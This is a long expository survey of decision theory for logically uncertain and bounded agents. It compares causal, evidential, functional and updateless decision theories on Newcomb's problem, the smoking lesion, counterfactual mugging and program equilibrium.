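CDT still recommends taking both boxes, whichever forecast she has deduced. EDT also recommends both, provided that both acts have defined values, because an act can't be evidence about something she is already certain of. FDT still recommends one box, because if its output had been "two-box", the predictor would probably have left the box empty. That counterfactual is relevant in FDT even when she knows the million is there.

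Schwarz thinks it is clearly rational to take both boxes when you can see what is in them. In his view, FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent faces a full box. A reader replied that if the predictor is infallible, a CDT agent can't face a full box, so Schwarz was giving CDT credit for success in an impossible situation. Schwarz answered that he meant a very reliable predictor that can be wrong.

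The reader's point is correct for an agent who has deduced an infallible forecast. The CDT agent works out that the opaque box is empty and takes both boxes, while the FDT agent works out that it is full and takes only that one. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still say that the FDT agent gave up $1,000 by not taking the other box.

### Eells's argument

Ellery Eells considered an agent who knows what she believes and wants but not yet what she will do. He argued that if she follows EDT, this knowledge will lead her to the same choices as CDT.

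The smoking lesion problem shows how. As before, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose everyone with the lesion gets cancer, nobody else does, and the lesion affects smoking only by giving people a taste for it. Here is an invented population of 1,000 people.

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Likes smoking and smokes | 360 | 40 |
| Likes smoking but abstains | 90 | 10 |
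| Dislikes smoking and abstains | 50 | 450 |

Of the 400 smokers, 90% have the lesion, compared with about 23% of the 600 who abstain. An EDT agent who doesn't know her own tastes values smoking at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000 and abstaining at about $767,000, so she abstains. But if she knows that she likes smoking, only the first two rows matter to her, and 90% of the people in each have the lesion. Abstaining is then worth $100,000, which is $1,000 less than smoking, so she smokes.

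The general argument has four steps. Let T describe her beliefs and desires, C the common cause (here the lesion), and *a* the act.

1. The common cause affects her act only through her beliefs and desires, so P(a | T and C) = P(a | T and not C). In the table, 80% of those who like smoking smoke, with or without the lesion.
2. She is certain of T, so P(a | C) = P(a | not C).
3. Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so P(C | a) = P(C | not a).
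4. The state she cares about is correlated with her act only because of the common cause, so the act is no evidence about that state either.

Philosophers call T a "metatickle". The name comes from an imaginary case in which the agent feels a tickle in her little finger whenever the million is in the box. Once she has noticed whether she feels it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the money. Eells argued that even without a tickle, a rational agent can always use her beliefs and desires as evidence instead. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor must have forecast her choice from something about her. If that feature influenced her choice through her beliefs and desires, and she knows what these are, EDT recommends taking both boxes.

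The agent has to know a lot about herself, but she must be unsure which rule she follows or whether she will carry it out. If she knew every logical truth and were certain that she would follow EDT, she could deduce her act from T, and one of the probabilities in step 3 would be undefined.

### Ratifiable choices

Richard Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion without assuming a common cause. He proposed that an agent should judge her options by the probabilities she expects to have once she has decided, not those she starts with. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best by the probabilities she would have after making it.

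If the agent has decided to take one box, she thinks the opaque box is probably full and she would do better by taking both, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. If she has decided to take both, she thinks the opaque box is probably empty, and taking both is still better. So two-boxing is the only ratifiable choice. The calculation is the same as for the agent who knows her own program, because in each case the agent already has the information that her act would otherwise have given her.

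Ratifiability is less helpful in Death in Damascus, where neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable.

Neither Eells nor Jeffrey explained in detail how an agent gets from her initial probabilities to her final ones, and when Skyrms modelled the process, it didn't always lead to two-boxing. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains why. Let g be the probability that the box is full given one-boxing, minus the probability that it is full given two-boxing. With the usual prizes, EDT favours one-boxing by

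$1,000,000 × g − $1,000

In Skyrms's model, g shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. If she begins undecided, with a large g, she leans towards one-boxing and g shrinks. She stops when g reaches 0.001, because the two acts then look equally good. She is nearly sure that she will take one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She ends up certain of two-boxing only if she was already close to it at the start.

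Huttegger thinks she shouldn't stop deliberating at a tie, because while g is above zero, her act still carries evidence that she hasn't taken into account. In his model, g keeps shrinking however undecided she is. Once it falls below 0.001, two-boxing looks better, and she becomes certain that she will two-box. Her probabilities given one-boxing are then undefined, so Huttegger makes them continuous with those she had just before. Eells had answered Skyrms by giving the agent a desire to decide quickly, but Huttegger objects that this desire isn't part of EDT.

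This is a good answer to Skyrms if further thought reduces g to zero. Even then, EDT and CDT don't agree about every problem. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* applies Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus and finds that the outcome depends on how the correlation fades as the agent deliberates, whereas in Newcomb's problem the way it fades makes no difference. *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988) had already argued that even ideal EDT and CDT agents would act differently in some problems where, as in Death in Damascus, neither act is better in every state. The two kinds of agent may also hope for different things when somebody else is choosing. For example, a mother who thinks evidentially and doesn't know whether her son likes smoking might hope to hear that he has refused a cigarette, even though smoking wouldn't harm him.

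### Agents who do not know themselves well enough

In 1981 Lewis conceded Eells's point that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem, at least if rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought that "decision theory should not be limited to apply only to the fully rational agent". Something other than an agent's beliefs and desires might influence her choice, or she might be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are before she acts. Such an agent can still ask what it would be rational to do, and EDT may give her the wrong answer.

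In this reply, Lewis, a leading causal decision theorist, defends CDT by asking what a theory recommends to agents who fall short of the ideal by lacking self-knowledge. Researchers in agent foundations ask a similar question, but about agents who lack logical knowledge as well as self-knowledge.

Huttegger replies that CDT is also demanding, since an agent might be unable to work out all the relevant causal relationships. He thinks we should compare the best version of each theory and ask separately who can follow it. This is reasonable if we want to know which theory is the better ideal, but it doesn't help someone who can't tell how much she likes smoking.

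Isaacs and Levinstein's proposal would help her. They begin with Jane, who thinks rain is 50% likely but is only 50% sure that this is what she thinks. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her probability for rain is not one half and costs her $1 if it is. By her own probabilities the bet is worth 50 cents, so she accepts it. But her probability is one half, so anyone with her beliefs who takes the bet will lose. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore propose "self-confident" versions of EDT and CDT, which evaluate acts by the agent's probabilities conditional on her actual beliefs, desires and available acts, whether or not she knows what these are.

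In one example, Susan is considering a Camel cigarette. She prefers Camels to Marlboros but isn't sure that she does. She also thinks, without being sure of it, that people who prefer Camels are more likely to have a condition that causes cancer. Under standard EDT, she should refuse, because accepting would be evidence that she prefers Camels. Self-confident EDT takes her preference as given, so smoking is no further evidence and she should smoke. She can work this out without knowing which brand she prefers, because the answer is the same either way.

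If a predictor relied only on an agent's beliefs and desires, self-confident EDT would presumably recommend two-boxing for the same reason, even if the agent didn't know what they were. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that a self-confident agent would bet her life to win a nickel that her beliefs and desires are exactly as they are, even though she might well expect to die. They reply that no theory can fully guide an agent who doesn't know what she believes.

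### Predictors who know more than the agent

Eells's argument also requires that the predictor use only the agent's beliefs and desires. Huttegger says an agent acts with "integrity" if her choice depends only on her probabilities, her utilities and the decision rule she endorses. If the agent thinks the predictor has noticed something else that affects her choice, her act remains evidence about the forecast however carefully she examines herself, and EDT may still recommend taking one box. Huttegger considers this a peculiar situation in which the person choosing isn't fully effective as an agent.

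Such a correlation would be quite ordinary for a program. Its behaviour may depend on a rounding error, the order in which it searches, or how it breaks ties, and a predictor that reads its code can take these into account. With the usual prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing if the remaining correlation exceeds a tenth of a percentage point.

An agent may also fail to do what she chose. *impartiality and causal decision theory* points out that even if the state is independent of her choice, given her beliefs and desires, EDT needs it to be independent of her act. Bas van Fraassen described slips that break this second independence. Suppose an agent has decided to take both boxes, but 1% of the time her hand slips and she takes only one, and the predictor can foresee slips. Taking one box is then still excellent evidence of a million, however well she knows herself. An evidential decision theorist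 might answer that the theory should evaluate only choices, since nobody can choose to slip. But then, unlike Jeffrey's original theory, it would not rank acts themselves.

Ramsey suggested a more general way to make EDT agree with CDT. He wrote that "any possible present volition of ours is (for us) irrelevant to any past event". If so, an agent can't treat her choice as evidence about a past forecast, even when observers can. Huttegger makes the weaker claim that this holds for agents who act with integrity.

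### Where the lesion statistics come from

Huttegger lists Ahmed, Horwich, Joyce and Seidenfeld among the critics of Eells's assumptions. But Ahmed also defends EDT against the smoking lesion. According to Schwarz, Ahmed and Huw Price have argued convincingly that a medical problem would have to be highly unusual for EDT to give the wrong advice. In the invented population above, for instance, the lesion would have to make people smoke by some route they couldn't notice in themselves.

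Researchers in agent foundations also object that the statistics may be impossible if everyone follows the theory under test. Suppose all 1,000 people follow EDT, don't know their own tastes, and believe the figures in the table. Then they all abstain, so there is no correlation between smoking and the lesion. If they do know their tastes, the 500 who like smoking all smoke. Smoking is then correlated with the lesion, but the correlation no longer deters any of them.

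So the figures must come from people who decide in some other way, and may not apply to an EDT agent. A philosopher can answer that the problem stipulates what the agent believes, and that we can judge a theory by what it recommends to anyone with those beliefs, however she came by them. This answer preserves the example as a test of what EDT implies, but doesn't show that EDT agents would do badly in practice.

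Newcomb's problem is less exposed to the complaint. If everyone one-boxes, there are no statistics about two-boxers either, but the predictor examines the agent's program, which gives her a reason to expect an empty box if she were a two-boxer. She has no such reason in the smoking lesion problem, where the lesion doesn't depend on an examination of her program.

### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

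Schwarz's contingent supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem", would suit an agent who knows every logical truth. To suppose it, she sets aside only her knowledge of which program she runs, so she can keep all her arithmetical beliefs and her probabilities stay coherent.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor examined the agent's program and would probably have noticed if she were a different kind of agent. She therefore gets the same figures as an FDT agent and takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, being the kind of agent who smokes wouldn't give her the lesion, so she smokes, as an FDT agent would.

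The two suppositions can lead to different choices when other people use the same theory. Schwarz imagines someone deciding whether to have a child, which she knows would make her miserable. She believes that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she probably wouldn't exist, and she would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having the child. But if she supposes only that *she* is the kind of agent who remains childless, her father's choice doesn't change and she still exists, so she can remain childless.

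The prisoner's dilemma against a copy is harder. If a factory installed the same program in both players, the agent has to consider whether it would also have made the other player a cooperator if she had been one. If she holds fixed that the two programs match, she compares a payoff of 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and she cooperates. If she holds fixed the other player's program, she defects. She still has to decide what to hold fixed, but the alternatives are now ordinary possibilities about a factory, so she doesn't need to imagine that mathematics is different.

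Philosophers had made proposals of this kind before FDT. Schwarz mentions Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" and David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, and complains that Yudkowsky and Soares cite neither. He doesn't accept the resulting advice, because he thinks the right choice in a situation generally doesn't depend on how the situation came about. He admits, though, that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Their disagreement doesn't depend on impossible suppositions, and logically omniscient agents could have it too.

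The table shows what each theory recommends to a logically omniscient agent in Newcomb's problem. The fourth column applies to an agent who supposes that she is a different kind of agent, as Schwarz suggests, or that FDT has a different output.

| What she knows about herself and the predictor | EDT | CDT | Supposing a different kind of agent or output | Surviving disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
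| Not her own program | One box | Both | One box | CDT against the other two |
| Her program and inputs; her hardware never fails | No comparison, on the usual definition | Both, on Stalnaker's and Lewis's formulas | One box | CDT against the fourth column |
| Her program and inputs; her hardware has unforeseeable failures | Both | Both | One box | EDT and CDT against the fourth column |
| Her program and the forecast | Both, if both acts have values | Both | One box | EDT and CDT against the fourth column |
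| Her beliefs and desires; the predictor uses nothing else | Both | Both | One box | EDT and CDT against the fourth column |
| Her beliefs and desires; the predictor knows more about her | One box, if enough correlation remains | Both | One box | CDT against the other two |

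## Choices that exist only for logically uncertain agents

Some problems in agent foundations, unlike Newcomb's problem, don't make sense for an agent who knows every logical truth, because they involve a gamble on a logical fact that the agent would already know.

### Counterfactual mugging with a coin

A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. She knows all this in advance. Abram Demski uses these figures in *In defense of open minded UDT*. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

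½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so she would gladly bind herself to pay. But suppose the coin has landed tails and she has made no promise. Under CDT she refuses, because paying brings about nothing good. Under EDT she also refuses, because she already knows how the coin fell and paying can't be evidence that it fell the other way. Under UDT she pays, because she judges the policy by the probabilities she held before the toss. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, her decision logically affects both the heads world and the tails world, and learning which one she is in does not change their weights.

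An agent who refuses to pay can still be consistent, as a commenter pointed out on researcher Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (February 2024). Under "sophisticated choice", the standard philosophical theory of planning, the agent foresees that she will refuse, so she never plans to pay and never breaks a plan. Wei Dai replied that such an agent would still rewrite herself to pay if she could do so before learning how the coin landed. The commenter agreed that the theory might therefore undermine itself, but thought it begged the question to call a theory stable only if its followers never need commitments.

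### The same offer with a digit of pi

In another version of the problem, the parity of a remote digit of pi replaces the coin. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays her $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid if the digit had been even. The predictor must not have picked a digit it knew to be even. An agent who hasn't computed the digit gives each parity a probability of one half, so a policy of paying again has an expected value of $4,950 for her.

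An omniscient agent knows the digit already. If it is even, a policy of paying is worth

0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100 = −$100

and there was never a time when she thought otherwise. UDT makes no difference here, because the probabilities she held before observing anything already included the digit. She would pay after a coin toss and refuse after an even digit.

UDT is therefore incomplete as a theory for logically uncertain agents. It tells an agent to use the probabilities she held before her observations, but computing a digit isn't an observation, so UDT doesn't specify whether she should judge the policy by her beliefs before or after the computation. She pays if she uses the earlier beliefs and refuses if she uses the later ones.

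The predictor can find out what the agent would do after tails by running her program and reporting tails. But if it falsely reports that the digit is even, the program may compute the digit and detect the lie. The predictor would then have to tamper with that computation and everything else in the program that depends on it, with no obvious rule for where to stop.

### How far back to go

One answer is to go back as far as possible, which Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, thinks is probably the original view. This may even mean going back to before the agent existed, since others may have reasoned about her code when deciding whether to create her. Another answer is to start at her creation or shortly afterwards, when she knows some basic facts about the universe. Wyeth spent a week discussing the question with many updateless decision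 theorists and found no agreement. He worries most about logical beliefs, since an agent bound by her early ones might follow a foolish policy forever because of a mathematical mistake.

Demski's example of the danger is a predictor that returns every week with the same offer about the same digit. Paying has an expected value of $4,950 each time under the agent's original beliefs, so under UDT she always pays. After a hundred weeks she has paid $10,000 to benefit a world in which arithmetic is different. Several readers were untroubled by this, and Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition.

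In his other, better example, the agent initially gives a 50% chance to being in a world ruled by lizards, who reward anyone whose policy is to refuse such offers on Earth. By her initial beliefs, paying is worth ½ × $4,950 = $2,475, so she should refuse if the lizards' reward exceeds $4,950. She should refuse even after learning that she is on Earth, whereas an agent who updates can then ignore the lizards. A commenter suggested that other imaginary worlds might reward paying and so cancel out the lizards' reward, but Demski thinks it unlikely that everything cancels. The claim that UDT agents pay in counterfactual mugging thus assumes a prior without such worlds, but a prior broad enough to learn from will contain many of them.

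Demski's proposal is to let the prior itself change slowly. Let Pₙ be the agent's beliefs after updating on everything she has learned by time n. At time t she applies UDT with the beliefs

P_f(t)

where f(t) never decreases and eventually passes every number, but may lag far behind t. If f(t) were always 0, she would follow ordinary UDT, and if it equalled t, she would update on everything at once. With a slow f, she pays the weekly predictor for a while and then stops.

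He also considers treating the policy as a bargain between the two possible worlds. Suppose the predictor will come five times and the agent starts with $500 in either world. To maximize expected money, she would pay all five times. One standard solution to bargaining problems, due to John Nash, instead maximizes the product of what the two sides end up with.

| Times she pays | Money if even | Money if odd | Product (millions) |
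|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.20 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.10 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

So she pays twice. Demski admits that the bargain is hard to motivate, because she gets nothing back in the world where she pays. The number of payments also depends on her starting money, since with $600 she would pay three times. A commenter suggested a simpler rule for the digit of pi, that she should stop paying on the day she would have discovered the digit if the predictor had never come.

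Another commenter objected that any such choice of prior is arbitrary. Nobody can tell in general which updates are safe, because some other agent might punish any particular one. Demski is willing to assume that no agent does. He argues for updating on the grounds that people don't know exactly which prior they endorse. If the designers of a machine had narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, and acting on the wrong one would be catastrophic, they would want the machine to find out which was right instead of hedging between them forever. This is a good argument for updating on something, but it doesn't determine how fast f should grow.

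Wyeth suggests applying EDT to the choice of a policy, using everything the agent knows now, including mathematics. An agent who heard about the pi offer before computing the digit would commit to paying, and one who had already computed an even digit would not. The risk is that an agent who can rewrite herself might do so in her first moments, when she knows least.

### Soto's trade-off

Soto's post extends the argument from coins to mathematics. An agent who might face the pi offer has a reason not to let her acts depend on the digit, because depending on it would break her coordination with the version of herself for whom the digit is odd. She also has reasons to use the digit, since a mathematical fact may help her in situations she can't foresee. It doesn't help to learn everything first and then choose what to ignore, because that choice would depend on what she had learned.

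Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. When such an agent learns something, she responds as her past self would have wanted. An example from the discussion of Demski's post supports Yudkowsky's objection. One envelope contains $100, the other costs whoever opens it $10,000, and a long computation determines which is which. Under ordinary UDT, an agent who knows the setup does the computation and opens the envelope with the $100, or opens neither if she has no time.

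Soto accepted the point and restated the problem. The agent has to use her early beliefs to decide which later discoveries her acts may depend on, and agents with different early beliefs will decide differently. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If a driver will swerve whenever she works out that her opponent won't, her opponent has a reason to keep going. She might do better to commit to keep going before she thinks about him, but if he does the same, they crash. Researchers call this a commitment race. An omniscient agent can't take part in one by cutting her reasoning short, because she has no reasoning left to do.

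One commenter proposed that agents should update on computations but not on observations. Such agents would still pay after a coin toss, and they would never have a reason to avoid thinking. They would lose money on the pi offer, but the commenter expected such offers to be rare and was willing to accept the loss. Soto replied that bargaining often has the same structure as the pi offer, and that other agents may not agree to give up the advantages of committing early. Citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, he also doubted that there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information. Another commenter defended the line, arguing that observations would still be informative to someone with infinite computing power.

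The proposal is attractive, since being free to think seems worth giving up some winnings in a contrived game. It is less clear how an embedded agent would apply it. If she reads the digit off a calculator, she both observes a screen and learns the result of a computation, so to apply the rule she would have to classify the calculator as part of herself or part of the world.

### An agent who can simulate her predictor

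In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor can reason at least as far as the agent. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) analyses a case, described by Gary Drescher, in which it can't. The predictor is too weak to run the agent's program, so it relies on a general understanding of how she decides. The agent can simulate the predictor completely.

1. She simulates the predictor and learns its forecast.
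2. Whatever the forecast is, taking both boxes now gets her $1,000 more, so she takes both.
3. The predictor can't simulate her, but it can follow steps 1 and 2. It forecasts that she will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty.

She gets $1,000. An agent too slow to run the simulation might have kept treating the forecast as dependent on her choice, taken one box and received $1,000,000. An FDT agent with the right logical counterfactuals would still take one box, but for a program that evaluates acts by what it can prove about them, the result depends on what the program and the predictor can each prove.

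The post formalizes this with two axiom systems, Peano arithmetic and the stronger ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. The agent looks first for a proof that some act yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and performs the first act for which she finds one. The predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof that she takes one box.

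| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | All proofs in Peano arithmetic | One box | Full |
| All proofs in Peano arithmetic | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | Both boxes | Empty |

In the first case, the agent's search always ends, so if she takes one box, Peano arithmetic can prove it by tracing her program step by step. ZFC proves that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about her choice is true. She can therefore prove that the box is full if and only if she takes one box. Assuming ZFC is consistent, she finds no proof that $1,001,000 is available, but she finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000.

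In the second case, the predictor's search always ends, so she can trace it and prove what the forecast is. If the box is full, she proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If it is empty, she proves that taking both yields $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better. She takes both either way, and the predictor can prove that she will.

A commenter noted that the agent in the second case doesn't know that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that she is right to take both boxes. He still found it worrying that she can prove that taking one box yields nothing but can't prove that it yields a million.

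The difference between the two cases disappears for an ideal agent. She already has every proof, so it makes no sense to ask whether she or the predictor has searched further. A bounded agent, unlike an ideal one, can also choose not to run the simulation, or decide beforehand to ignore its result. For that reason, one commenter on Demski's post thought this problem was a better test of updateless policies than repeated muggings. But deciding beforehand raises the earlier difficulty again, because the agent has to think long enough to see how the predictor will respond to her policy, but not so long that she works out the forecast.

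Giving every agent more computing power doesn't necessarily help either. Soto compares beating a human at Go, which gets easier as a player improves, with beating a copy of oneself, which doesn't. He thinks reaching agreements good for all parties may be more like the second task, because each party also gets better at outwitting the others.

### What Dai thought was unsolved

*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists seven open problems. Dai wrote that he wasn't sure UDT was even on the right track.

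1. People care about themselves in particular, and not only about how the whole world goes. UDT assumes that agents have no such values.
2. Commitment races also occur between agents who are only thinking, and the most obvious form of logical updatelessness is hard to make work.
3. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from the fact that one exists as an observer. UDT turns their rival methods into different preferences, but it is unclear where those preferences come from.
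4. CDT agents can profit from living among UDT agents.
5. Game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
6. UDT agents know their own source code, so they can treat their correlation with other agents as a mathematical problem. People don't have their source code.
7. Nobody knows how to define logical conditionals or counterfactuals so that they lead to reasonable decisions.

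The earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs illustrate the fourth. Suppose 90% of a large population follow UDT, the rest follow CDT, and nobody can tell which is which. The UDT agents cooperate, because they would get only 1 each if they all defected. They average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while the CDT agents, who defect, average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

As far as Dai knew, none of the seven problems had a definitive solution, and most were wide open. Work from 2025 bears on at least two of them. The embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe don't need their own source code, because they treat their acts as evidence about which universe they are in. This is some progress on the sixth problem, but it relies on the evidential rule, so it doesn't address the seventh. Wyeth suggests, on the second problem, that a suitable prior might make almost every commitment look bad until the agent had become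 wise enough to choose well, though he doesn't know how to construct such a prior.

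## What counts as a rational choice for a bounded agent

A chess player with two minutes on her clock can't find the best move in every position, but she can still play well or badly. If we judged her only by whether she found the best move, most of her play would count as irrational. We could instead judge the program or habit that produces her moves, or whether her play improves over many games. The same move can be rational by one of these standards and irrational by another, and limited computing power causes problems for each of them.

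### Acts and the cost of thought

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" when he argued that economists should replace their perfectly rational agent with one limited to the information and computing power that real organisms could have. His best-known proposal is satisficing, in which the agent sets an "aspiration level" and searches until she finds an option that meets it. For example, someone selling a house might accept the first offer of at least $280,000.

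This can be the best policy if searching is costly. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000, earlier offers stay open, and waiting for another one costs $2,000. If the seller already has an offer of $280,000, there is a 20% chance that the next will be higher, by $10,000 on average. Waiting therefore gains her 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,000 on average, which equals its cost. She should wait if her best offer is lower than $280,000 and accept if it is higher.

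But she had to do some arithmetic to find that figure, and most problems are harder. Russell and Subramanian write in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that satisficing helps describe how real agents behave, and they grant that theorists have calculated the best aspiration level for certain problems. But they say satisficing never became a general theory of how a bounded agent *should* decide.

In 1971, I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type I is ordinary maximization of expected utility, which ignores the cost of thinking. Type II is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II chess program with a minute per move would examine whichever continuations lead it to the best move it could find in that minute. Russell and Subramanian object that working out which continuations to examine may be harder than choosing a move. A program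 that spent the whole minute working this out would have no time left to examine them.

### Deciding how long to decide

If an agent has to decide how to think, she may also have to decide how to make that decision, and so on. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, addresses this regress, starting from Savage's question of whether a theory can account for the time and effort that thinking takes without paradox.

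In one of Lipman's examples, an agent chooses between two acts. One pays $100, and the other pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. She could choose at once, test whether the number is prime, or first buy a book about algorithms. Each option brings new uncertainty, such as how long the test will take, and each way of reducing that uncertainty is a further option. A theorist who assumes that she picks the best procedure at some stage of this regress seems to bring back the perfect rationality he wanted to avoid.

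Lipman starts with a set D₀ of acts and a set S₀ of states that the agent considers possible. As in Hacking's theory, these states needn't be logically possible. D₁ contains the acts and every procedure for computing something about S₀ before acting. The agent may be unsure how well those procedures work, so Lipman adds states to represent that uncertainty. D₂ contains the procedures that can investigate this larger set of states, and so on.

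Even infinitely many steps leave some options out. A procedure that investigates something from the lowest level, then something from the next, and continues upwards for as long as it runs belongs to none of the sets D₀, D₁, D₂, …, because each covers only finitely many levels. Lipman therefore continues the construction with transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond infinity. He limits how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can draw on, though the limit may be infinite, and proves that the construction eventually reaches a set of options D and a set of states S with two properties.

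1. D already contains every procedure for investigating S.
2. S already represents all of the agent's uncertainty about D.

There is then no further level, and Lipman assumes that the agent picks whichever option in D seems best to her.

The theorist, not the agent, goes through all these levels to make sure that the model leaves nothing out. Lipman concludes that it is consistent to model a bounded agent as choosing optimally, which is a good answer to Savage's worry about paradox. But the proof doesn't show how to find D and S for a real person. Also, "optimally" means only that the agent does what seems best to her, so an agent who is convinced that arithmetic is a waste of time chooses optimally if she never does any.

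Lipman takes the agent's view of her options as given and allows that it may depend on how they are presented. An agent choosing from a list of 45,000 strategies will probably notice if the second is always better than the first, but she may miss this if the better one is listed 20,000th. Lipman later looked for axioms for such agents in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999).

### The best program for a machine

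Russell and Subramanian propose to evaluate programs, because a designer chooses a program and not the individual acts it will produce. Let M be a machine, and let p(E) be the probability of each environment E in some class. Let V(l, M, E) be the utility of what happens when program l runs on M in E. A program is bounded-optimal if it maximizes

Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E)

among all the programs that M can run. A perfectly rational agent maximizes the corresponding sum over all functions from observations to acts, including those that no program on M could compute in time.

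A chess program that searched every game to its end would choose excellent moves but lose on time. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^(2²⁶) programs, and at least one of these must have the best average result against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules. So there is always a program that meets the standard, even if nobody knows which one.

Another of their examples has three routines for solving the same problem.

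| Routine | Running time | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| B | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| C | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds. The program then acts on the best answer it has, and gets nothing if it has none. Running C alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because C finishes in time only 30% of the time. Running B alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running A and then B is also worth 0.25, since the program has a 50% chance of having only A's answer at the deadline and a 30% chance of having B's. Both of these programs do better than running C, the most accurate routine, although C would be the best choice if the deadline were known to be eight seconds away.

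### When declining is better than computing

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass 2014) applies a similar idea to games in which computation lowers a player's payoff. In its simplest example, a player receives a random odd number and may say whether it is prime. She wins $2 if she is right, loses $1,000 if she is wrong, and gets $1 if she declines to answer. Traditional game theory ignores the effect of computation on her payoff, so by its standard she should work out the answer however long the number is.

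In a more precise version, the number has 31 digits, and any program that does more than give a fixed response costs $2 to run. The cost is only for illustration, since a modern computer can test such a number almost instantly. About one in 35 odd numbers of that size is prime.

| Program | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Decline | $1 |
| Test the number and answer correctly | $2 − $2 = $0 |
| Always answer "composite" | about −$27 |

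The best program declines. If the test cost less than $1, the best program would run it.

This recommendation depends on evaluating the program over all the numbers it might receive. If the number is prime, a program that answers "prime" without calculating costs nothing to run and wins $2, which is better than declining. Halpern and Pass note this difference and explain that judging the program on that number alone assumes a player with enough experience of the game with that number to know whether it is prime. For a player who lacks this knowledge, they suggest adding a state in which the number is prime and another in which it is composite, though only one of these is logically possible.

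Bounded optimality is informative only for a suitably varied class of problems. If the class contains only a bet on the 87,653rd digit of pi, the best program simply prints the right answer. The machine's limits hardly matter, because someone else has in effect already found the digit. The definition also doesn't specify which class to use when judging an agent who has a single bet to make.

Someone also has to find the best program. Halpern and Pass assume that players already know it from experience or analysis, and they don't include the work of finding it in the players' computation. Russell and Subramanian leave that work to the designer. Both proposals avoid the regress by not counting the search against the agent.

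### Players who are programs

In games, a player may also need to predict what other players will do. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) observed that game theorists had at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium, each with a serious claim to be right. In the second part of the essay, Binmore (1988) explores what treating rational players as computing machines involves.

Two such machines can't always predict each other. Suppose each of two programs receives the other's code and chooses heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both always predicted correctly and chose the best reply, the choices would have to both match and differ. So at least one program must sometimes predict wrongly or never finish. Unlimited speed and memory wouldn't change this, so even Binmore's idealized players have limits.

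The difficulty doesn't arise in every game. If both programs win by matching, and a program that never answers counts as having chosen heads, the first can simulate the second and copy its choice. This works against any opponent. If both programs do this, they simulate each other forever, but both count as having chosen heads, so they still match.

Lowering an agent's payoff for using computation can also leave a game without an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass consider rock-paper-scissors with a penalty for choosing at random. Against any given strategy, some fixed choice does at least as well as randomizing even before the penalty, so neither player should randomize. But if both make fixed choices, at least one of them would do better by switching. The players therefore can't both follow the advice to choose the best program given the other player's program.

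A penalty for using memory can also make cooperation stable. In Halpern and Pass's repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can gain 2 by defecting in the last round, but she needs memory to keep track of when it comes. If each round counts 10% less than the one before, defecting in a fiftieth and final round is worth only about 0.01 at the start. If the penalty for the memory is larger than this, both players can do best by playing tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

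Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) shows that programs can cooperate even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2 with the payoffs used earlier. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

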